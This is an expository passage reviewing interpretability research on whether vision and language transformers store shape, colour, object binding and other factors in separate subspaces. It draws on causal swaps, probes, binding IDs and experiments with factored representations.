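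The search was stricter than necessary. In models that spread an object over four patches, all four shared one rotation and one mask. During training the researchers also shuffled the source object's patches, so the top right corner of the base object might receive information from the bottom left corner of the source. That can only work if every patch carries information about the whole object. This is unsurprising for colour, which each patch shows directly, but more impressive for shape, because each patch covers only part of the outline. At test time the researchers matched the corners up again, so the reported scores are for the easier arrangement. CLIP gave similar results in a version with larger patches, where each object fits into one patch.

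As a control, Lepori and colleagues took the information from the wrong object in the source image. If the subspaces held information that the network spreads across the whole image, this should also have worked. It did no better than chance, so the subspaces appear to describe individual objects.

The match-to-sample scores should be interpreted more cautiously. Changing one pair's judgement always changes the final answer, so a swap could sometimes succeed by carrying over the source image's final answer instead of a colour. Lepori and colleagues calculate that this would work about half the time and give exactly the wrong result the other half. It may explain why the scores stay near 50 per cent in deep layers, but not why they are well above that in early layers.

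DINO, MAE, the ImageNet model and the model trained from scratch all showed less separation than CLIP and DINOv2. Therefore, not every vision transformer develops separate storage when it learns this task.

### Colours that no object has

Once the search has found a colour subspace, we can write any vector into it, including one that matches none of the 16 colours. Lepori and colleagues used this to test whether the later comparison depends on memorised colours and shapes. They took two objects that differed only in colour, gave both the same new colour vector, and checked whether the model's answer became "same". They also gave matching objects two different new vectors to check whether the answer became "different".

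Sums of two real colour or shape vectors worked best, and averages of two worked to some extent. Vectors with each number sampled separately from the range seen in real objects had limited success, and purely random vectors had none. Success was highest in layers 2 and 3. The comparison therefore extends beyond the 16 trained values, though not to arbitrary vectors. Sums and averages kept a separate vector for each of an object's four patches, while the sampled and random tests put one vector into all four, which could also have affected the result.

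The match-to-sample task also let the researchers look for the intermediate judgement of whether each pair matched. From layer 5 of CLIP onwards, a linear probe could make this judgement with almost perfect accuracy. Adding the probe's "different" direction to the representation of a matching pair reliably reversed the network's judgement at layer 5, but did so much less often in later layers, where the probe still worked. The information remained readable after the network had stopped using it, which is the limitation of probes described in the first section.

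A model that separates shape and colour on simple images can still fail on photorealistic ones. DINOv2 separated the two well on the flat shapes but scored 48.0 per cent on the photorealistic scenes, against CLIP's 93.9, even though its attention went through both stages there. The researchers ran their swaps only on the flat shapes, so it is unclear whether DINOv2 failed because it encoded the objects poorly or because it couldn't compare them properly.

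### Can the search find a subspace that the network doesn't use?

DAS rewards any subspace that produces the desired answer, so it might create a mechanism instead of finding one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this could happen with a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first hidden number has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

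Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden layers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. If we instead swap along the diagonal between the first two numbers, the difference of 4 in the first number is spread equally over both, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, so this swap also appears to work perfectly, even though neither of the first two numbers affects the output in a normal run.

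Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, a language model, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives away some milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They searched for two directions that record which name comes first, one inside an MLP in layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components could not read.

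| Location | Reduction in preference | Answers changed | Reduction after removing the unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and swapping all of the MLP's activations did not reduce the preference at all. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concluded that the search had activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream largely kept its effect, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem because every update to a token must pass through it.

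Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the test also classifies as illusory the direction that everyone agrees is correct. In the copying network, removing the unread part of the third number's direction lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8. They also regard a method that changes 4 per cent of answers as having found nothing, and criticise another experiment for training on a single pair of facts. In their view, a direction that works only because of unusual geometry is still a fact about the network.

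The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues also report that DAS succeeds in the residual stream, and Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop the method, co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Both groups would want a high success rate on examples not used in the search. Lepori and colleagues worked in the residual stream and tested on new images, so their result avoids the main objections.

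A related concern is that the search may be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the search may use any non-linear transformation instead of a rotation, it can match practically any network to any algorithm. In experiments, such searches reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the problem, and these restricted searches do fail in practice. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), swaps from a Boundless DAS search for the carried digit in addition problems worked on only 1.6 per cent of new problems in one model and 12.5 per cent in another. Lepori and colleagues' results provide a similar check, since the same search with the same freedom found nothing in their models' deep layers.

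A swap can also produce a vector that the network never produces from a real input. Suppose a network's vectors fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common methods, including DAS, produce such unnatural vectors. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the vector activates a part of the network that no real input activates and that part happens to give the expected answer.

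If a swap turns a red star blue, we can check whether the resulting vector resembles that of a real blue star. During their search, Grant and colleagues applied a penalty that pulls each swapped vector towards the average of real vectors with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the swapped vectors more like real ones without making the swaps less accurate. If the same penalty also worked for shape and colour, it would considerably strengthen the case for separate storage.

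### Did the fine-tuning create the separation?

Every model had been fine-tuned on a task that depends on both shape and colour before anyone looked for the two subspaces, so the separation could come from the fine-tuning. The most useful comparison would be the same swaps before and after fine-tuning, but it is missing.

The task doesn't require separate storage, though. Two identical objects have matching codes even if those codes mix shape and colour, so a network could answer correctly by comparing whole objects. MAE got 98.0 per cent of the discrimination images right with less separation than CLIP. The model trained from scratch on the same 6,400 images also showed weaker separation, although it learned the task less well. Both results suggest that at least some of the separation in CLIP and DINOv2 came from pretraining.

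Work on models without fine-tuning supports this, but less directly. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested whether the vector such a model produces for a whole image is approximately a sum of one part for each property, such as a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. Their models included CLIP, the similar SigLIP and three generations of DINO. They estimated the "red" vector by averaging the vectors for all images of red objects.

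They scored the fit with R², the share of the variation that the sums explain. On the four objects from the first section, the plain and rotated codes both score 1. The product code scores 0.5, because its colour number fits perfectly and its other number doesn't fit at all. The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6 after some rescaling of their vectors, and a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The models therefore have some of the required structure, but a good deal of mixing remains.

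The directions were clearer. When the same property changed in different objects, the vectors moved in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. For changes to different properties, the similarity was about 0.1, or nearly perpendicular. In an untrained network it was 0.32. With DINOv3 and a coloured version of dSprites, the pattern held for position and size as well as shape and colour, the two properties that Lepori and colleagues tried. But measuring stored vectors doesn't show that the network uses the separate directions, and each vector describes a whole picture instead of one object among several.

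*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to separate figures from their backgrounds, then tested them on images with randomly replaced textures. The probes still worked for most models, whether trained with labels, on images alone or on images with text, so the information they use must depend largely on shape. The study doesn't show that this information distinguishes one shape from another, or that the models store texture separately.

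The two stages also appear in newer models. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models two example pictures with the same pattern, such as small-large-small, and asked which of two new pictures belonged with them. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern. In two of the larger Qwen3.5 models, early layers grouped the pictures by object and later layers grouped them by pattern. The smallest model showed no such shift and answered at chance.

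Minegishi and colleagues also intervened on single attention heads in Gemma-4-26B. The head that most favoured the objects was in layer 12, and the one that most favoured the pattern was in layer 28. When they switched off the three strongest pattern heads, the accuracy of direct answers fell to chance, but it recovered completely when the model could reason in words first. They see the same order of stages as in the earlier study. But because their interventions replaced the outputs of whole heads, the results don't show whether shape and colour are separate in the early stage.

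None of these three studies repeats the shape and colour swap on a model without fine-tuning. The original result also depends on simple images. Each comparison involved only one or two objects, each in a fixed block of patches, so the experimenters always knew where to intervene. Real objects cover many patches, share some of them with their neighbours and rarely have a single colour. How a network keeps track of which patches belong together is a separate problem.

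### How the result compares with the 2018 definition

The definition that Lepori and colleagues cite has three conditions, and the swaps bear on each of them differently.

**Matching changes to the code.** The first condition requires a group of changes to the world, each with a matching change to the code. Every change in a group must be reversible, and overwriting a colour isn't. If a red star and a green star are both turned blue, the result doesn't show which was which. Moving every colour one place along a fixed list of 16 is reversible, and someone could build the matching change to the code out of swaps by looking up the current colour and writing in the next. The experiments did not include this, but the condition is easy to meet if different objects have different codes.

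The second condition, equivariance, would require that swapping blue into the vector of a red star give exactly the vector of a real blue star. The experiments checked only whether the network's final answer was right, which is a much looser standard because many different vectors can lead to the answer "same".

**Separate parts.** The swaps give the most support to the third condition, that each kind of change affects only its own part of the code. A colour swap that turns "different" into "same" has to leave the shape intact, at least in the information that the later layers use. But the researchers searched for each property separately, with its own rotation and mask, so the two subspaces didn't have to be perpendicular and could even overlap. A stricter test would learn both subspaces with a single rotation and give each its own set of numbers.

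The definition also describes the whole code, while these subspaces belong to the patches of one object in a few early layers. So the experiments show something close to the third condition for shape and colour, but leave the second largely untested. They don't test the β-VAE paper's older standard of one unit per factor, because the search can rotate the code first.

### Does the amount of pretraining matter?

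Lepori and colleagues suggest that CLIP and DINOv2 did best because they were trained on the most images, not because of their training methods. CLIP learned from captions and DINOv2 from images alone, but each was trained on over 100 million images. The ImageNet model was trained on 14.2 million and showed the two stages loosely, while DINO and MAE were trained on 1.28 million and did not show them. An earlier study by Raghu and colleagues had found that vision transformers with more pretraining data tend to attend to nearby parts of the image in early layers and to the whole image in later ones. On this account, more data leads a model to represent each object first, and later layers can then compare the representations.

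The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on five pretrained models that differ in more than the number of images. Even the most similar pair, DINO and DINOv2, use different patch sizes. Accuracy also doesn't always rise with the amount of data, since MAE beat the ImageNet model on both tasks with less than a tenth as many images. Uselis and colleagues found similar R² scores across all their pretrained models, including the first DINO, which is some evidence against the idea that scale determines how separate the properties are. However, they used a different measure and did not fine-tune the models.

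A more direct test would be to train one design by one method on increasing numbers of images and run the swaps at each size. Lepori and colleagues propose studying how the stages develop during training. They also show that networks trained from scratch learned the discrimination task much better, without more data, when training rewarded them for separating shape and colour or for attending within objects before comparing them.

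## Do transformers keep track of which features belong to which object?

Most objects cover several of a vision transformer's patches. Features in the same patch stay together automatically because a single vector holds them. But to connect a cup's handle to its rim, the network has to link separate patches. Slot Attention has a built-in mechanism for this, which ordinary vision transformers lack. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) found that many of them learn to link the patches anyway.

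### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li and colleagues trained probes to judge whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each patch's vector, adds the two sums and compares the total with a threshold. A quadratic probe multiplies numbers from one vector by numbers from the other:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^{\top} W y + b\right).$$

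Here x and y are the two vectors, W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose an image shows a cup and a plate, and each patch's vector contains a number that is +1 if the patch belongs to the cup and −1 if it belongs to the plate. Adding these numbers gives 2 for two cup patches, −2 for two plate patches, and 0 for one of each. Because the sum for the mixed pair falls between the sums for the matching pairs, no single threshold on the sum can separate mixed pairs from matching ones. A threshold on the product can, because the product is +1 for both kinds of matching pair and −1 for a mixed pair.

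Attention also compares tokens by applying a learned transformation to each token's vector and multiplying the results. If a network stores object membership in this form, its next layer can use it to attend to other patches of the same object.

The probes learned from ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlined objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The table shows the best layer of each large model, with its depth as a fraction of the whole network:

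| Model | Accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 0.13 |

These four models have much the same design, so their differences must come mostly from training. MAE barely beats the baseline and scores below the 77.16 per cent that Li and colleagues got from a single threshold on the distance between patch embeddings.

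Some of the quadratic probe's success could come from recognising classes, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to the same object. But it did better than a probe that assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes. It also did better than a restricted version that multiplied each number in one patch's vector only by its counterpart in the other's, which suggests that the signal is spread over many coordinates.

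For a harder test, Li and colleagues made a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, the middle layers increasingly separated the individual objects, and the later layers grouped all the cars together. Identical patches can differ only in their position encodings, so the network needs location to separate identical cars. Patch positions became harder to read at around layer 21 of 24, which may explain why the later layers grouped the cars together.

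### Removing the binding part

Li and colleagues assume that each patch's vector is the sum of two parts:

$$h = f + b.$$

The feature part f describes properties of the patch such as colour and texture, and the binding part b encodes which other patches it belongs with. Subtracting the vectors of matching patches on two identical cars should nearly cancel f and leave the difference in b. With four identical cars, these differences formed separate clusters along three directions, which suggests that the binding part occupies a small subspace. Ordinary photographs rarely contain identical patches, so the researchers estimated b in them from the quadratic probe's weights.

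They then shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. In a second test, they used the correct object outlines to move each patch's binding part towards the average for its object. The scores measure how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. Semantic segmentation labels regions by class, while instance segmentation also separates individual objects.

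| Change to the binding part | Semantic score (%) | Instance score (%) | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Shuffled for half the patches | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| Shuffled for all patches | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Full shuffling cut the instance score by a fifth, more than the semantic score, which fell by a ninth, as we would expect if the signal concerns individual objects. The rise in the training loss suggests the signal also helps with DINOv2's original training task.

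However, if the split between f and b isn't clean, shuffling b also scrambles some of the features. A stronger test would shuffle an equal number of random directions as a control, as in amnesic probing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split is a simplification. They tested only segmentation, and they acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks, such as visual reasoning. They also leave open how different kinds of training produce the binding signal.

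### Object binding or local grouping?

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking distant ones. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar probe links patches of the same object at different distances. The results fit a curve that falls and then levels off:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

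Here d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and c is the level it settles at. For objects covering at least 64 patches in DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. The curves for smaller objects were almost the same. CLIP showed a similar decline on COCO, another set of photographs, while MAE had almost no signal to begin with.

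Accuracy was lowest on large objects because they contain more pairs of distant patches. For pairs from the same object, accuracy was 97.5 per cent on objects covering 2 to 4 patches and 61.6 per cent on those covering 64 or more.

The probe also had more trouble separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. The gap was 12 to 13 points and remained when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances or only objects of similar size. A simple measure of the similarity between the two vectors showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so general similarity accounts for less than half of the probe's gap. Partly hidden objects were no harder to separate than fully visible ones of the same size.

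Singal attributes the decline with distance to the network's representation rather than the probe, because three kinds of probe all showed it. This isn't conclusive, since all three were trained on pairs in which patches of the same object tended to be closer together than patches of different objects. Patch positions can be read from the vectors, so the probes may have learned to use distance to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. Training them on pairs matched for distance would test this.

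The evidence points to a signal between full object binding and purely local grouping. Full binding would link any two patches of a chair and separate them from every other chair, while local grouping would link only neighbouring patches that look alike. DINOv2 could tell overlapping deer apart and reconnect separated parts of the same deer, but only a few such pictures have been examined. Across whole datasets, the signal looks more like local grouping with some help from object class. Later layers could still link a whole object by chaining local links, for example from a cup's handle to its side to its rim, but they might also join two similar cups that touch.

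Grouping patches also leaves part of the binding problem unsolved. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines an object as a particular combination of features, and binding information as information about which objects are present or absent. A network could group the patches of a red square correctly and still confuse it with a blue one when answering a question.

### Binding IDs in language models

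The idea of splitting a vector into a content part and a binding part came from research on language models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer "Paris" for Alice and "Bangkok" for Bob, a model has to connect each person with the right country. These connections hold only in this text, so the model can't have learned them in training.

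Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each vector:

| Token | Content | Binding ID |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | 1 |
| France | France | 1 |
| Bob | Bob | 2 |
| Thailand | Thailand | 2 |

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same ID as Bob. The ID contains no information about people or countries, so the same two IDs would work for any two pairs.

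If the tags are vectors that the model adds to the content, an experimenter should be able to swap them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the second and first countries' vectors over many texts, which cancelled out the content and left only the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

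In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original pairings fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Swapping the IDs of the people instead had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets of IDs restored accuracy to at least 0.97, because the original pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Moving the vectors to different positions in the text made little difference either, so the ID encodes more than a word's position. IDs also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71 accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for IDs from the capitals task itself and 0.33 for guessing.

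This is a form of disentanglement, because content and pairing can change separately. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model tested, but not in every task. In one question-answering task, the model linked the two items more directly.

### What changed with longer lists

Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families lists of up to 20 groups, such as a person and a food they love. By then, the common view was that a model finds the answer by its position in the list. If Ann is in the second group, the model would retrieve the food from the second group.

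Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this positional mechanism with two others. A lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains Ann. A reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself. To tell them apart, they copied the vector at the final token from one run into another:

| | Pairs in the text | Question | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
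| Run copied from | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

After the copy, a positional mechanism would give "jam", which is in the second pair of the original text. A lexical mechanism would give "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original text, and a reflexive one would give "pie".

The model used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups, position dominated at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. There, the model often chose a group near the intended one, as if its information about position were imprecise, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped to narrow the choice.

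The reflexive mechanism, though it seems roundabout, helps because these models can attend only to earlier words. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" in Tim's vector. To answer "Who loves tea?", it therefore needs another way to retrieve "Tim".

A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted Gemma-2-2B's answers after such copies with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler text, the positional signal almost disappeared for groups in the first half of the list, except the first group. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

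These results are consistent with the earlier swaps, which worked on short lists. They show that one kind of tag isn't enough for longer lists, and that a model can use other clues when the tag becomes unclear.

### Position as a tag in vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the patch vectors from a vision transformer to a language model, which processes them alongside the words. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, tags objects by their location in the image. They call these tags position IDs.

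They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them. To complete the caption, the model went through three stages:

1. It matched the objects already in the caption to their locations in the picture.
2. In layers 18 to 21, certain attention heads worked out the location of the remaining object.
3. In layers 21 to 27, other heads attended to the patches at that location and retrieved the object's colour and shape.

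Assouel and colleagues tested the last stage by asking the model for the colour of a particular shape in a picture of four objects. Attention compares the current token with a vector for each patch, called its key. The researchers estimated the part of the keys that depends on location and swapped it between two objects. The model then gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. The same swap in earlier layers had much less effect.

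Location is a sensible tag because even two objects that look exactly alike can't occupy the same place. But this result comes from a single model given simple shapes on a grid, so other models may work differently.

### How well do current models handle many similar objects?

How well transformers keep track of which features belong to which object depends heavily on the scene. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models whether a picture contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, so a model has to bind them, that is, track which colour goes with which shape. With 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 0.50 and o4-mini 0.54, about the same as guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.98. All the models scored perfectly when the target was the only red letter.

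The best models have largely overcome the problem on this kind of task. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter when the target was present, which suggests that it searched step by step. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens in total. But on a task that sounds easier, Claude wrongly reported a tilted bar in 49 of 100 cases where all the bars were vertical.

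Real scenes are much harder. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, introduced MIMO-Bench, in which the target has an average of 47.7 neighbours of the same category. A typical question describes one plant or person among many and asks about a property such as colour or pattern. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Real photographs | Generated images |
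|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 46.5 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 45.5 | 73.0 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 34.3 | 34.3 |

Mundra and colleagues could not explain why the two newer Gemini models did so much better on generated images, and they treat these scores as an anomaly. They did not test the newest models available by late 2026, and they ran the two Gemini models at a low reasoning setting, so the table may understate what current systems can do.

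The models had a similar weakness in counting. When 14 objects matched the description, their answers were 9.6 too low on average. When none did, their answers were about 1 too high, often because they counted similar objects.

Not all of these are binding errors. The questions can be long and require several steps, such as finding a shelf, then a row, then a bottle. The photographs are also large and detailed. Cropping the images around the target raised the average score of 13 open-weight models from 39.5 to about 48 per cent, still far below their average of 76.2 on standard tests.

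### How a model can hold a binding signal and still make binding errors

To answer a question, a model has to select the right object as well as store which features belong together. That selection can fail even when every object's code is correct. Suppose a model is looking for a green T and stores each letter as two numbers, +1 for green or −1 for red and +1 for T or −1 for L. The target is (1, 1). Multiplying each code by the target's, number by number, and adding the results gives these attention scores:

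| Letter | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Green T | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Green L | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Red T | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Red L | (−1, −1) | −2 |

The green T always has the highest score, but attention divides its weight among all the letters. With 49 red Ls, the green T gets 53 per cent of the weight. With 49 green Ls and red Ts, it gets only 13 per cent, so most of what the model retrieves comes from the wrong letters. A network can reduce this problem by making its attention more selective. Tripling the scores, for example, would raise the green T's share from 13 to 89 per cent.

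Real models show the same kind of interference. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched for a target, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. Objects that shared one feature also had partly similar codes. Storing colour and shape separately can therefore make an object easier to describe but harder to find among objects that share its colour or shape.

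Shared features also weaken the tags themselves. Assouel and colleagues compared grids of objects with distinct features to grids in which many objects shared a colour or shape. Position IDs were less clear in the second kind, and the model made more mistakes. The researchers then replaced the vector at the final token, in layer 18, with an average from the clearer grids for the same target location:

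| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement gave the model the right location and recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which shows that the model could often read the features correctly once it had that location. The binding IDs in language models have a similar weakness. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical IDs, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, although both IDs were still present.

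Marking the target directly in the image also raised the average score on MIMO-Bench, by about 15.5 points. Many mistakes on real photographs therefore happen while the model is locating the object, before it reads the object's features.

One remedy is to process the objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering, and another to answer directly. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the test pictures contained several targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects still did well. After training on pictures with at most 10 objects, the listing version could also count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero at the larger counts.

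In Molmo, a model that had already learned to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. Attention controlled which object the model pointed to next, since replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the list made the model write the later object's coordinates and continue from there.

Pointing is not yet a general solution. On real photographs, it improved counting beyond the range seen in training, but both versions struggled even within that range. The method also needs worked examples with correct coordinates for each task, which are easy to generate for coloured letters but much harder to obtain for everything people might ask about a photograph.

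## Do transformers trained only to predict the next token separate the factors behind their data?

The full set of factors behind a large transformer's training data is unknown, so *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to predict the next token in data generated from chosen factors. The transformers represented each factor in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. They did this early in training even when keeping the factors separate made the predictions worse. The evidence from real language models is more mixed.

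### 242 dimensions or 10

Suppose a machine is always in one of three hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and may change state. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state but can keep updating the probability of each one, such as 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The three probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so only two can vary freely. For this kind of machine, called a hidden Markov model, these probabilities contain all the information in the past symbols about future ones.

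Five such machines running side by side have 3⁵ = 243 combined states. A joint representation stores a probability for every combination, while a factored representation keeps five separate estimates:

$$\text{joint: } 3^5-1=242 \text{ dimensions}, \qquad \text{factored: } 5\times(3-1)=10 \text{ dimensions}.$$

With ten machines, the joint form would need 59,048 dimensions and the factored form 20.

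Two switches, each either up or down, illustrate the difference in geometry. Let a be the probability that the first is up and b the probability that the second is. The factored form stores a and b. If the two estimates are independent, the joint form stores ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and (1 − a)(1 − b). As a and b vary, these four numbers span three dimensions, one each for a, b and ab.

A linear probe can read *a* from either form, since adding the first two joint numbers gives *ab* + *a*(1 − *b*) = *a*. A successful probe therefore doesn't show which form a network uses, but the number of dimensions its representation takes up does.

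### When separate estimates lose nothing

The factored form loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent. This means that once the observer has seen a token, the estimate for each factor can be updated without reference to the others. In symbols, the matrix that updates the joint estimate after a token is a product of one matrix per factor. For two factors,

$$(\eta_1\otimes\eta_2)(T_1\otimes T_2)=(\eta_1T_1)\otimes(\eta_2T_2),$$

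where η₁ and η₂ are the separate estimates, T₁ and T₂ are their updates, and ⊗ forms all products of an entry on the left with an entry on the right. If the joint estimate starts as a product, it remains one, and the separate estimates are enough to reconstruct it.

Suppose each of the two switches is equally likely to be up or down, and a token reports "up, up" but may be faulty. With separate faults, each half of the report independently has a 50 per cent chance of being random. With a shared fault, there is a 50 per cent chance that the whole report is random.

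| Probability after the report | Separate faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| First switch is up | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second switch is up | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both are up | 0.5625 | 0.625 |

The last number is 0.75 × 0.75 when the faults are separate and higher when the fault is shared, because then if one half of the report is genuine, so is the other. The factored form stores (0.75, 0.75) in both cases, so it does not record this difference.

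Conditional independence still allows factors to influence one another. For example, the second machine's behaviour may depend on the symbol the first one emits, because the token reveals that symbol to the observer.

### What the transformers learned

Shai and colleagues used five factors. Three were hidden Markov models with three states each, so estimates of their state vary in two dimensions. The other two can't be described by any finite number of hidden states, but their estimates also vary in two dimensions.

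At each step, three factors each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, each with its own token, and a marker for the start of a sequence brings the vocabulary to 433. The token numbers are arbitrary labels, so they don't show which tokens share a symbol or that there are five factors.

The main model was a four-layer GPT-2-style transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, trained to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. The researchers used PCA to count the dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variation in the residual stream. By this measure, the factored form should take 10 dimensions. The joint form should take 135 rather than its full 242, because it varies very little along some directions.

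The model started at about 100, fell below 10 early in training and settled at 11. Linear regression recovered the estimates for all five factors. This model could hardly have learned the full joint form, though, because its stream of 120 numbers is too small to hold it. A larger model with 480 numbers is a stronger test, and it also tended toward the factored form.

To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied one factor's symbols while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the subspaces together spanned 12 dimensions, so they shared few directions. Subspaces that share no direction aren't necessarily perpendicular, since two lines can meet at 45 degrees. A second measure, based on the angles between subspaces, showed that the two main directions of each factor became close to perpendicular to those of every other factor.

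The factors were already separate in the token embeddings, before any attention. The embeddings used about 12 directions, the number needed to represent each factor's symbols separately, with two for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor.

Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other kinds of data. In one, the factors formed a chain in which each depended on the symbols emitted by the factors before it. In the other, noise sometimes replaced the whole token, like the shared fault in the switch example.

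| Data | Does the factored form lose information? | Dimensions for 95% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | No | 11 |
| Chain of factors | No | 10 |
| Independent factors with noise | Yes | About 10 early on, more later if the noise is strong |

### Factoring when it hurts prediction

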